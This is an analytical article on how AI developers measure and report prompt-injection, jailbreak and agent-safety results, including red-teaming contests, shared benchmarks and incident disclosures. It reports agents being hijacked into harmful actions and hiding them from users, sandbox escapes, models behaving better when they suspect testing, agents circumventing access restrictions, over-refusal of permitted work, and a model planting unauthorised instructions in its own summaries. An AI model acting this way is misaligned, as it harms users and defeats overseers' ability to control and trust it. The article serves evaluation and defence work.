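Even the 2.3% limit applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test. The red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.8 card that the attacks might miss weaknesses specific to other models. Opus 4.8's results without safeguards are identical in its own card and the Opus 5 card, so Anthropic evidently reused the attacks to test Opus 5, two releases after the model they were developed against. Anthropic did not repeat the warning in the browser section of the Opus 5 card.

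For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan also held a one-week contest in which expert red-teamers attacked that model directly, without knowing which model they faced. The equivalent contest for Opus 5 was still being set up when the card came out.

The headline was also wrong about which part of the system produced the result. Anthropic reports in the same table that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and in 71 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, the success rate against Mythos 5 was zero too, so auto mode seems to explain most of the result. Customers who leave auto mode off still have the probes, but Anthropic left out that configuration because it wanted to compare the unprotected model with its safest set-up.

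Safeguards that stopped every attack in an earlier test let some through in a harder one. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attacks on that model in a previous browser test succeeded in one of 148 cases without safeguards and in none with them. The rule of three would have put the upper limit on the success rate with safeguards at 2.0%. In the 129 harder scenarios, attackers got through the safeguards in 6.2% of scenarios with extended thinking and 3.1% without it. The 2.0% limit was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the old scenarios, and attackers can invent new ones.

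The coding test followed a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 had a 0% attack success rate over 200 attempts without safeguards. Shade then failed to find successful attacks against Anthropic's latest models, so Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a stronger version on models that included Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives no new result for Opus 4.6 in the Opus 4.8 card, but it reports that the stronger attacker succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 36 of 40 scenarios when the model used extended thinking, and in all 40 when it did not.

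OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and, in the surrounding test system, planted an easier target that a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-6 Astra card that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult problems, so the zero does not establish that the model would respect every limit elsewhere. Anthropic's result of 0 of 129 needed a similar caveat.

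### When the measure changes

Two Anthropic system cards give different success rates for browser attacks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards. In the model's own card, with extended thinking, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, and 3.9% of scenarios had at least one success. In the Opus 5 card, the figures are 0.08% and 0.8%. The model and the attacks were apparently the same, but the safeguards differed. The tests in the earlier card used "deployed safeguards", which were probably the probes alone, while those in the later card used auto mode.

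The sixfold improvement is based on small counts, with about six successful attempts in one card and one in the other. Without extended thinking, the rate rose from zero successes to one.

The size of a reported improvement can depend more on which earlier model the developer uses for comparison than on which safeguard it uses. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes the fall in the computer-use rate from 7.14% to 0.54% as a large improvement over Opus 4.8, which it was. But Opus 4.7, the release before Opus 4.8, had scored 0.46% with extended thinking, also with one scenario in 14. Most of the gain therefore reversed Opus 4.8's decline. The Opus 5 card's table omits Opus 4.7, so readers have to open the previous card to see this.

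Anthropic disclosed the loss in the Opus 4.8 card, writing that the model was less robust than Opus 4.7 but more robust than Sonnet 4.6. It also acknowledged a "slight regression" in coding with safeguards on. "Slight" understates the change, since the attempt-level rate rose from 0.43% to 2.09% with extended thinking. The company defended the change as a better balance between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms, in which a model mistakes harmless text for an attack and disrupts the user's work. That may be right, but the card's prompt injection section gives no figure for the reduction in false alarms, though it includes tables showing the loss of robustness.

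Anthropic has also replaced whole tests. Through Opus 4.8, it reported results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a set of 19 scenarios with attacks from a large public competition. It then retired the benchmark because its models were close to the best possible score. Opus 4.8 still had room to improve, since an attacker with 100 attempts had a 9.6% chance of success, up from 6.0% against Opus 4.7. But that increase of 3.6 points amounts to less than one of the 19 scenarios, so Anthropic's complaint that the benchmark had become noisy is fair. The replacement has 28 scenarios and also covers graphical computer use, but its results stop at 15 attempts, so they are less informative about very persistent attackers.

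The browser test has changed at least twice since late 2025. In the version for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of the attacks the model encountered without safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards of the time and 1.4% with new ones. These results aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 5, because the attacker, the environments and the number of attempts have all changed.

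Two more recent Anthropic tests measured a different failure, in which a coding agent uses files or credentials outside the sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to stay in. The first test covered more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reports rates of 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. Anthropic published the second test, Siren, later that month, and it also used weakened sandboxes. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

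The two sets of figures may come from the same test, scored differently, since Siren separates reaching for an outside resource from misusing it, but neither outlet confirms this. The models rank similarly in both sets. Each set shows the rate falling by about half from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, but comparing Mythos 5's rate in the first set with Mythos 5.1's in the second would give a fall of two-thirds.

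Mythos 5.2's low rate also may not carry over to real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Counting more scenarios does not correct for a model behaving better when it recognises a test.

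Most of Anthropic's changes to its tests were sound. A test on which every model scores near zero can't show whether a new model is better, and as attackers improve, an unchanged test becomes easier relative to real attacks. The refreshed browser test also made Anthropic look worse. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in one of 148 cases on the old test and in 14% of scenarios on the new one. A company that only wanted flattering numbers would have kept the old version. Anthropic also re-ran older models on the new tests and warned readers not to compare the coding results with those in earlier cards.

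Anthropic's weaker reporting choices removed comparisons that readers could otherwise have made. It had already published results for Opus 4.7 on the same tests and could have kept a row for that model in the Opus 5 tables. It could also have kept a column for the browser agent with probes alone, which is how some customers use it. Both omissions made the new model look better, whatever the reason.

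### Refusals, and the rate that belongs beside them

In prompt injection tests, the user is honest and a third party is malicious. Anthropic also tests how its models respond to malicious users. For Opus 5, it gave its coding agent, Claude Code, 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware or software that monitors people without their consent. It ran each request ten times, without the extra safeguards that customers may have. Opus 5 refused in 89.00% of the 610 runs, which leaves about 67 in which it did not.

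A model that refused every request would have a 100% refusal rate but be useless. Anthropic therefore also ran the same number of requests that sound suspicious but that it permits, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Opus 5 helped in 99.82% of these runs and failed to help in about one.

Claude Sonnet 5's results show why the second number is needed. The model refused 92.37% of malicious requests, more than Opus 5, but helped with only 91.55% of permitted ones. Compared with Opus 5, it complied with malicious requests about 20 fewer times and failed on legitimate ones about 50 more times. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how much harm each malicious request could do, which neither percentage measures. In the summary of the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic called the results "more mixed" and said the model refused legitimate requests more often than Sonnet 4.6.

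Opus 5.5 went in the other direction two months later. It had a low refusal rate and helped with permitted security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic compared. Computer use seems to have followed the same pattern. In July, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of harmful computer-use tasks. In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6%, more than Opus 5.5 did. If Anthropic did not change the test in between, its flagship model's refusal rate fell by more than ten percentage points in one release.

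How prominently a company reports such a loss also matters. Near the top of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), a paragraph on safety describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". Anthropic is more careful in the card, which says that Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported there, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. The launch paragraph mentions neither this weakness nor the low refusal rate, so readers had to open the card to learn about them.

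Haiku 5.5's results were also mixed. It refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests in ordinary conversation. But Help Net Security also reports that it did worse than Haiku 4.5 in longer conversations about weapons when developers used it without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model). It was less resistant to prompt injection than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on an outside benchmark, mostly because of graphical computer use.

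When a developer discloses that a model has got worse in some way, its fix may reach only some users. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model, gave worse answers than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic wrote that it had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, and that it was working on a training fix for future models. Companies that build their own products on the model don't automatically get that prompt, so their products could still have the problem.

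A lower score can also result from flawed scoring. thezvi noticed that Fable 5.2's safeguard results had slipped somewhat and suspected that the model was often right where the scoring rules marked it wrong. Outsiders can't easily check this without reading the individual answers.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the prompt injection figure missing from its summary. On an internal test of indirect attacks, the defence rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The card's most detailed table of failures, however, covers mistakes an agent makes when no one is attacking it.

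OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to complete every task. It counted how often the models caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data. It ran each model with and without the confirmation policy that customers get by default, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

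| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
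| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The gap between the two models in this test also depends on the policy. Astra's overall failure rate was 82% lower than Sol's without the policy and 63% lower with it, which is how customers use the models. The policy more than halved Sol's failures but made little difference to Astra's, and Astra's rates of data exfiltration and service disruption were slightly higher with it. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or margins of error with the table, so readers can't tell whether those small increases are real.

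Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports failures that remain after large improvements. When Astra met a warning or an access restriction during a task, it tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that it ran the test without safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

A comparison with an older model can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI tested its models with cyberattack jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its refusals, and reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests while Sol refused 59%. In the card, OpenAI explains that it builds its fixed set of jailbreak prompts with attackers who were trying to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expects those models to do badly. If the 59% comes from such a set, part of the gap is due to how the prompts were made. Anthropic's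 browser test has the same bias. Opus 4.7, the model its red-teamers had attacked, did worse than Opus 4.8 on that test, although it was more robust than Opus 4.8 in computer use.

OpenAI tried to limit the problem by taking half of the jailbreak prompts from an attacker it had not used to train Astra. This helps show whether Astra can resist attackers it was not trained against, but it does not make the test fair to Sol if the attacker was still looking for weaknesses in older models.

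Like Anthropic, OpenAI has dropped tests that its models had nearly mastered. The two it dropped were older prompt injection tests. It also warns that its figures for an older model may differ from those in the original card, because they may come from a later version of that model than the one it launched. After publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly, and it recorded the correction in the card's change log.

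### Google's relative figures

Google's model card for Gemini 3, now about a year old, is harder to use in this way because, according to VentureBeat, it gives changes relative to an earlier model but no absolute rates. A relative change can show that a new model fails less often than the old one, but a 50% fall could mean a drop from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. A customer deciding whether to let an agent read company email needs to know the absolute rate.

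## Whether figures from different companies can be compared

In June 2026, VentureBeat published a grid of four companies' prompt injection results for corporate security teams. It listed a 31.5% attack success rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser and a robustness score of 0.963 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It found no injection rate from Google. For Meta, it used a test in which separate guardrails cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%. VentureBeat warned against concluding from the grid that Anthropic's agents are the easiest to hijack, because each company had measured something different. It considered Anthropic's high figure a sign of fuller disclosure.

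Anthropic's figure is accurate but easy to misapply, because it applies to the model with all added safeguards off. No customer of Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, uses the agent that way. Developers who build on the model through Anthropic's API don't get those safeguards, according to VentureBeat, so the figure is more relevant to them. The red-teamers had developed these attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, although VentureBeat described the attacker as adapting in real time.

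OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection in two sentences and one row of scores. The test concerns connectors, which give a model access to outside services such as a user's email or files, and it uses attacks OpenAI already knew about. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 0.971, GPT-5.4 0.998 and GPT-5.5 0.963.

If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the small fall from 0.998 to 0.963 means a large rise in successful attacks. GPT-5.4 let through 0.2% of them and GPT-5.5 let through 3.7%, about eighteen times as many. Because a score of 0.998 could be rounded from anything between 0.9975 and 0.9985, the true increase could be as low as 15-fold or as high as 25-fold.

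OpenAI didn't define the connector score or comment on its fall. For the jailbreak test on the previous page of the card, it reports a worst-case success rate for the defender, so the connector score may not be a simple share of attacks. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi also complained about the missing definition and argued that 99.8% was far too high for a realistic test.

VentureBeat's entry for Meta missed a document. It reported that Meta had no card for a closed model and relied on open weights, so it used results for LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails that developers can put around a model. But Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* carries the date 28 April 2026 and covers the model behind the company's Meta AI assistant. In it, Meta compares Muse Spark with three rivals on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and ART, the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic has since retired.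 These are the shares of single attempts that succeeded:

| Benchmark | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| ART | 6.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Meta's own model did worst on both. Meta called its agent tests a baseline for the future, because most of the attacks assumed users had connected outside tools to the model, which the current product did not allow. Meta covered prompt injection again in its later report on Muse Spark 1.1.

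The table also partly fills the gap VentureBeat found for Google, since it includes two rates for a Gemini model. And it shows that rates aren't necessarily comparable just because they share a benchmark name. Meta has published AgentDojo rates of 1.75% for LlamaFirewall and 11.7% for Muse Spark, but the first is for guardrails and the second is for a model running without them.

### What has to match

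*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each estimate must be accurate. In the paper's example, a drug trial breaks the first condition by comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Nobody would accept the result, however large the trial.

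The two best-known entries in VentureBeat's grid differ, or may differ, in every respect that matters:

| What has to match | Anthropic's 31.5% | OpenAI's 0.963 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and direction | Share of attempts that succeed; lower is better | Undefined score; higher is better |
| Surface | Browser | Connectors |
| Attacker | Professional red-teamers, with attacks developed against an earlier model | Known attacks |
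| Number of attempts | Ten per scenario | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Off | Not stated |
| Model settings | Extended thinking on | Not stated |
| Grader | A program in each test environment | Not stated |

Even one company's figures can be confusing, because some count successful attacks and others count successful defences. In August 2026, OpenAI added indirect prompt injection results to its GPT-5.6 card, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 3.77%. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra lists the same result as a defence rate of 96.23%. GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 is almost identical, but it comes from the older connector test, so the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI made no progress between the two models.

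A difference in the number of attempts can make one method look nearly three times as effective as another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study of jailbreaks that reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The study used the new method to generate 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising one, but generated only one response per request with the older method. If a request works only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88% against the same model, so much of that method's apparent effectiveness could have come from repetition. This comparison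 is also approximate, because the two studies used different graders.

The same model setting can improve one safety result and worsen another. Extended thinking lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% on Anthropic's coding test, but raised it in the browser. Readers therefore can't apply a standard correction when a company reports only its results with thinking on.

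The grader is the easiest item to overlook. Many tests use a second AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect as a formula:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes × (1 − true rate))

In their example, attacks succeed against each of two models 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's outputs. The measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes about the two models. These rates would result if the judge caught 90% of successful attacks on the first model and counted 30% of failed ones as successes, but caught 76% and miscounted 16% for the second. In practice, one team found that its judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful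 one, an error they rarely made with other models.

False alarms matter more when successful attacks are rare, as they now are in many prompt injection tests. Suppose 0.5% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly counts 1% of the failed ones as successes. The measured rate is then about 1.5%, three times the true rate. A program that checks whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file should make fewer of these errors than a model reading transcripts, if the check is well written.

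The requests used in the attacks also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that another study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules in only one case, while seven requests were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Models that answered the two allowed requests looked unsafe even though they had followed the rules.

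### Gray Swan's competition

Many of these problems disappear if one organisation tests every company's models in the same way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan, the security firm behind the Shade attack tool. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from nine developers. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task for a user, and the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. The scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tool use. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

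In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. A program usually checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply. By this standard, 8,648 attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5. The gap was much smaller when the same attacks were grouped by scenario. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 of the scenarios that counted and against Opus in 13, a ratio of less than three to one. The requirement to hide the attack also widened the gap. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it roughly half the time. Opus concealed it only about a quarter of the time, which implies that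 it took the action in about 2% of attempts. If a test counted every harmful action, hidden or not, the ratio would be about eight to one.

Dziemian and colleagues also caution that participants could choose which anonymous models and scenarios to attack, and that a few skilled people produced many of the successful attacks. The number of attackers per model was fairly even, though, and the ranking stayed largely stable throughout the contest. The organisers also turned thinking off for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thinking can raise or lower the attack success rate, so this may have helped or hurt Google.

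The surface mattered more for some models than for others. Gemini was most vulnerable in computer use, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% in tool use. Opus 4.5 was also weaker in computer use, but most models were weakest in tool use. If Google had reported only tool use and another company only computer use, readers could not have corrected for the difference.

After the contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The attack success rate rose to 2.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as expected, since every attack in the set had already worked on some model. The ranking also changed. Gemini had been last, but Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier now did worse, at 53% and 51%.

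The replay results also depended on which model the attacks had originally beaten. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, whereas the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. A developer could therefore test a strong model on a large set of attacks that had all beaten a weak model, and truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%.

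### The shared benchmark

The fullest recent comparison between companies comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built after the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and several developers. It has 28 new scenarios, in which a successful attack does something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. The builders collected attacks in another contest and kept 1,130 that worked well across different models, about 40 per scenario. Anthropic published these results in the Opus 5 card in July 2026, all with extended thinking:

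| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was about fifteenfold with one attempt and tenfold with 15. Anthropic accurately emphasised that a single attempt was more likely to succeed against Sol than 15 attempts were against Opus 5.

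The main reason for caution is that Anthropic reported these figures and ranked first. A company has more reason to adopt a benchmark, and to present it prominently, when its models do well on it. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested its competitors' models through their public endpoints, which may include such safeguards. If they do, the competitors' underlying models are weaker than they appear, so this flaw would understate Anthropic's lead. Competitors would also be harder to compare with one another, since some endpoints may have more safeguards than others.

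Contestants attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro directly when producing the benchmark's attacks, so the attacks were unusually well suited to that model, and Anthropic warned that Gemini's result was not directly comparable. Google may face another disadvantage, because after the first competition Gray Swan gave the participating labs the attacks on their own models so that they could strengthen those models. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as partners in designing that competition, but not Google.

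With 28 scenarios, small gaps mean little. If every scenario counts equally, each is worth about 3.6 percentage points. Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by the equivalent of one scenario, so their order could easily change with a slightly different set. Sol trails Opus 5 by 18 points, or about five scenarios. Opus 5's 2.0% could come entirely from one scenario in which the attacker succeeded about half the time.

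OpenAI's tests and the Gray Swan benchmark rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the strongest of the three and Luna the weakest by a wide margin. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's defences using GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find attacks, which may explain part of the discrepancy if all three models learned to resist those attacks equally well. A customer choosing between Luna and Sol on security grounds would pick Luna based on OpenAI's tests and Sol based on Gray Swan's.

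GPT-5.5 has at least three published results. If OpenAI's connector score counts attacks, it implies that 3.7% succeeded. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which attacks coding agents through channels other than the user's instructions, found an attack success rate of 41.8% for GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAI's Codex program and 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash running inside Gemini CLI. Comparing those two rates is fairer than comparing OpenAI's 3.7% with any of Anthropic's rates, but it compares whole products, each combining a model and a program. *SkillSafetyBench* also ran a model from the Chinese company MiniMax inside both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which helps to separate the program's effect from the model's.

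### Attackers who adapt

The Gray Swan benchmark allows 15 attempts, but the attacks come from a fixed list. After the benchmark results, Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, citing a paper by Nasr and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The paper tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with attackers who adapted their methods to each defence. According to a summary by Dziemian and colleagues, these attackers easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

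Static tests are a weak basis for comparing companies, because even a fair test can give the same score to two systems that differ in how well they resist new attacks. Suppose two developers both report no successful attacks from the same list. One has trained its model to recognise the phrases on the list, while the other has limited what its agent can do after reading untrusted text. An adaptive attacker would probably get past the trained model by rewording the attacks, but would find the restricted agent much harder to exploit.

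Adaptive tests are hard to standardise. If an attacker adapts to each model, every model faces different attacks, and the result depends on the attacker's skill and persistence. A fair test would give the same attacker the same time and number of attempts against each model. Gray Swan's competitions come reasonably close, because a large pool of people attacked anonymous models over the same weeks. But the published benchmark contains only a fixed set of attacks from that process. Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition with new scenarios and newer models, which would give developers less time to prepare for each set of attacks.

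### When two companies tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published their findings on the same day in August. OpenAI (2025) called it a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation and said it would help ensure that models kept facing new and challenging scenarios. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the exercise covered four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4).

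*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which mostly examined how the models behave of their own accord, including whether they flatter users, report wrongdoing to outsiders, try to preserve themselves or help people cause harm. Anthropic also tested whether the models were capable of undermining safety evaluations and oversight.

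VentureBeat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both found that reasoning models, such as o3 and the Claude 4 models, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, because the companies wrote their tests separately and had competing interests. The finding compares types of model, so it doesn't rank the two companies.

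The exercise's design made it hard to rank the models. Both companies eased some external safeguards and tested the models in simulated settings, so the results may not match what customers would have seen. Each company also wrote its own tests, presumably with its own models' habits in mind, and another company's model can fail such a test for reasons the designers did not anticipate. The results also dated quickly, because by the time they appeared OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said was substantially better in some of the areas tested.

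Even so, the exercise let one company run its test on a competitor's model with the competitor's consent, and system cards rarely contain such results. The competitor could also publish its own findings at the same time, which gave each side a reason to be fair. Meta had no such arrangement when it compared Muse Spark with three rivals, but its comparison gains credibility because Meta published figures in which its own model came last.

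### Proposals for standard reporting

Companies could also agree on what to report while continuing to run different tests. The most detailed proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), lists 28 criteria in six categories and gives examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist when they write a system card, and outsiders can use it to judge a finished one. The first version covers only tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so it does not apply directly to prompt injection.

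*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for all types of AI assessment, focused on the circumstances of an evaluation and the constraints on the people who carried it out. Its premise is that reports of evaluations are incomplete and inconsistent because no standard exists, so readers cannot interpret the results properly. The Gray Swan results show why this context matters, since a reader who saw only the ranking would not know that Anthropic had published it or that Gemini 3.1 Pro had helped supply the attacks.

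Researchers have made the clearest use of STREAM so far. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM's criteria. All three cards predate the standard, so the comparison can't show whether developers have changed their reporting in response to it. It is unclear whether any of these developers now follows either checklist when writing its cards.

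A similar checklist for prompt injection would be short. If OpenAI had stated what its connector score counted, how many attacks it ran and which safeguards were on, readers could have converted 0.963 into a failure rate and calculated a margin of error. They still could not have compared it with Anthropic's browser result, because reporting standards reveal differences between tests without removing them. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a mismatch is often impossible to fix afterwards unless the tester kept detailed records of individual attempts. If developers shared such records, outsiders could at least recalculate one company's results using another's number of attempts and way of counting successes.

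### Which comparisons are sound

Versions of one company's model can be soundly compared when the test, settings and safeguards stay the same and the change is large relative to the number of scenarios. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the improvement from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 amounts to one scenario out of 28, which would be weak evidence alone. It is more convincing because Anthropic's coding, computer-use and browser tests all improved too. The fall in OpenAI's connector score is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 was less robust than GPT-5.4 to the attacks in that test, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how strong that evidence is without knowing the number of attacks.

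A shared test can support a broad ranking of companies if the gap is wide and other tests give similar results. Claude models have ranked first for resistance to prompt injection in Gray Swan's competition, on its later benchmark and on both benchmarks in Meta's report. Three of the four tests are linked to Gray Swan, which also supplies Anthropic's attack tool, so they are not fully independent. But the fourth, AgentDojo, is a separate benchmark, and Meta had no reason to favour Anthropic. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Claude models were more resistant to prompt injection than their main rivals up to July 2026.

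The order below first place is much less certain. Muse Spark did far worse than GPT-5.4 in Meta's tests but slightly better than the newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's. The two companies used different attacks, and Meta tested Muse Spark as it was, whereas Anthropic tested it through a public endpoint that may have added protection. The July ranking is also becoming outdated, because GPT-6 Astra let through far fewer attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test. If even part of that gain carried over to Gray Swan's attacks, OpenAI would be much closer to Anthropic than in the July figures.

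Figures from different companies' own tests can't be used to rank their models. A connector score against known attacks can't be converted into a browser rate against professional red-teamers without knowing how each model would have done on the other's test. VentureBeat's most useful advice for buyers was to run the same attacks on every agent they are considering, with the permissions and data access each would have in use.

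## What incident reports reveal about failures outside planned tests

When a developer plans a test, it decides how many times to attack the model or tempt it to misbehave, so it can report failures as a share of attempts. Incident reports rarely include a total against which to compare failures. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had written unauthorised instructions into 27 of the summaries it makes for itself during long tasks. That count alone doesn't show what share of the model's summaries contained such instructions.

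An incident report establishes that a failure is possible. Planned tests can miss that failure, because someone has to think of a failure before testing for it. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that developers can learn only so much in the lab, since some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Sheahan looks for these failures in how users react to a model's answers. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI said in December 2026 that tests a developer repeats for each model are good for spotting regressions but cover only known risks in selected environments.

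### OpenAI's first six reports

Hürriyet Daily News reports that a case can qualify for disclosure under OpenAI's framework of 16 September if a model acts without authorisation, tries to evade oversight or coordinates with other AI systems without approval. These criteria apply at every stage from development to deployment.

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes what happens after an employee flags a case. Safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. Two have deadlines, of six and 12 business days. The third has no fixed limit and is generally for complex cases involving third parties, so the public may wait longest to learn about incidents that affect people outside the company. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case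 should be public and are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

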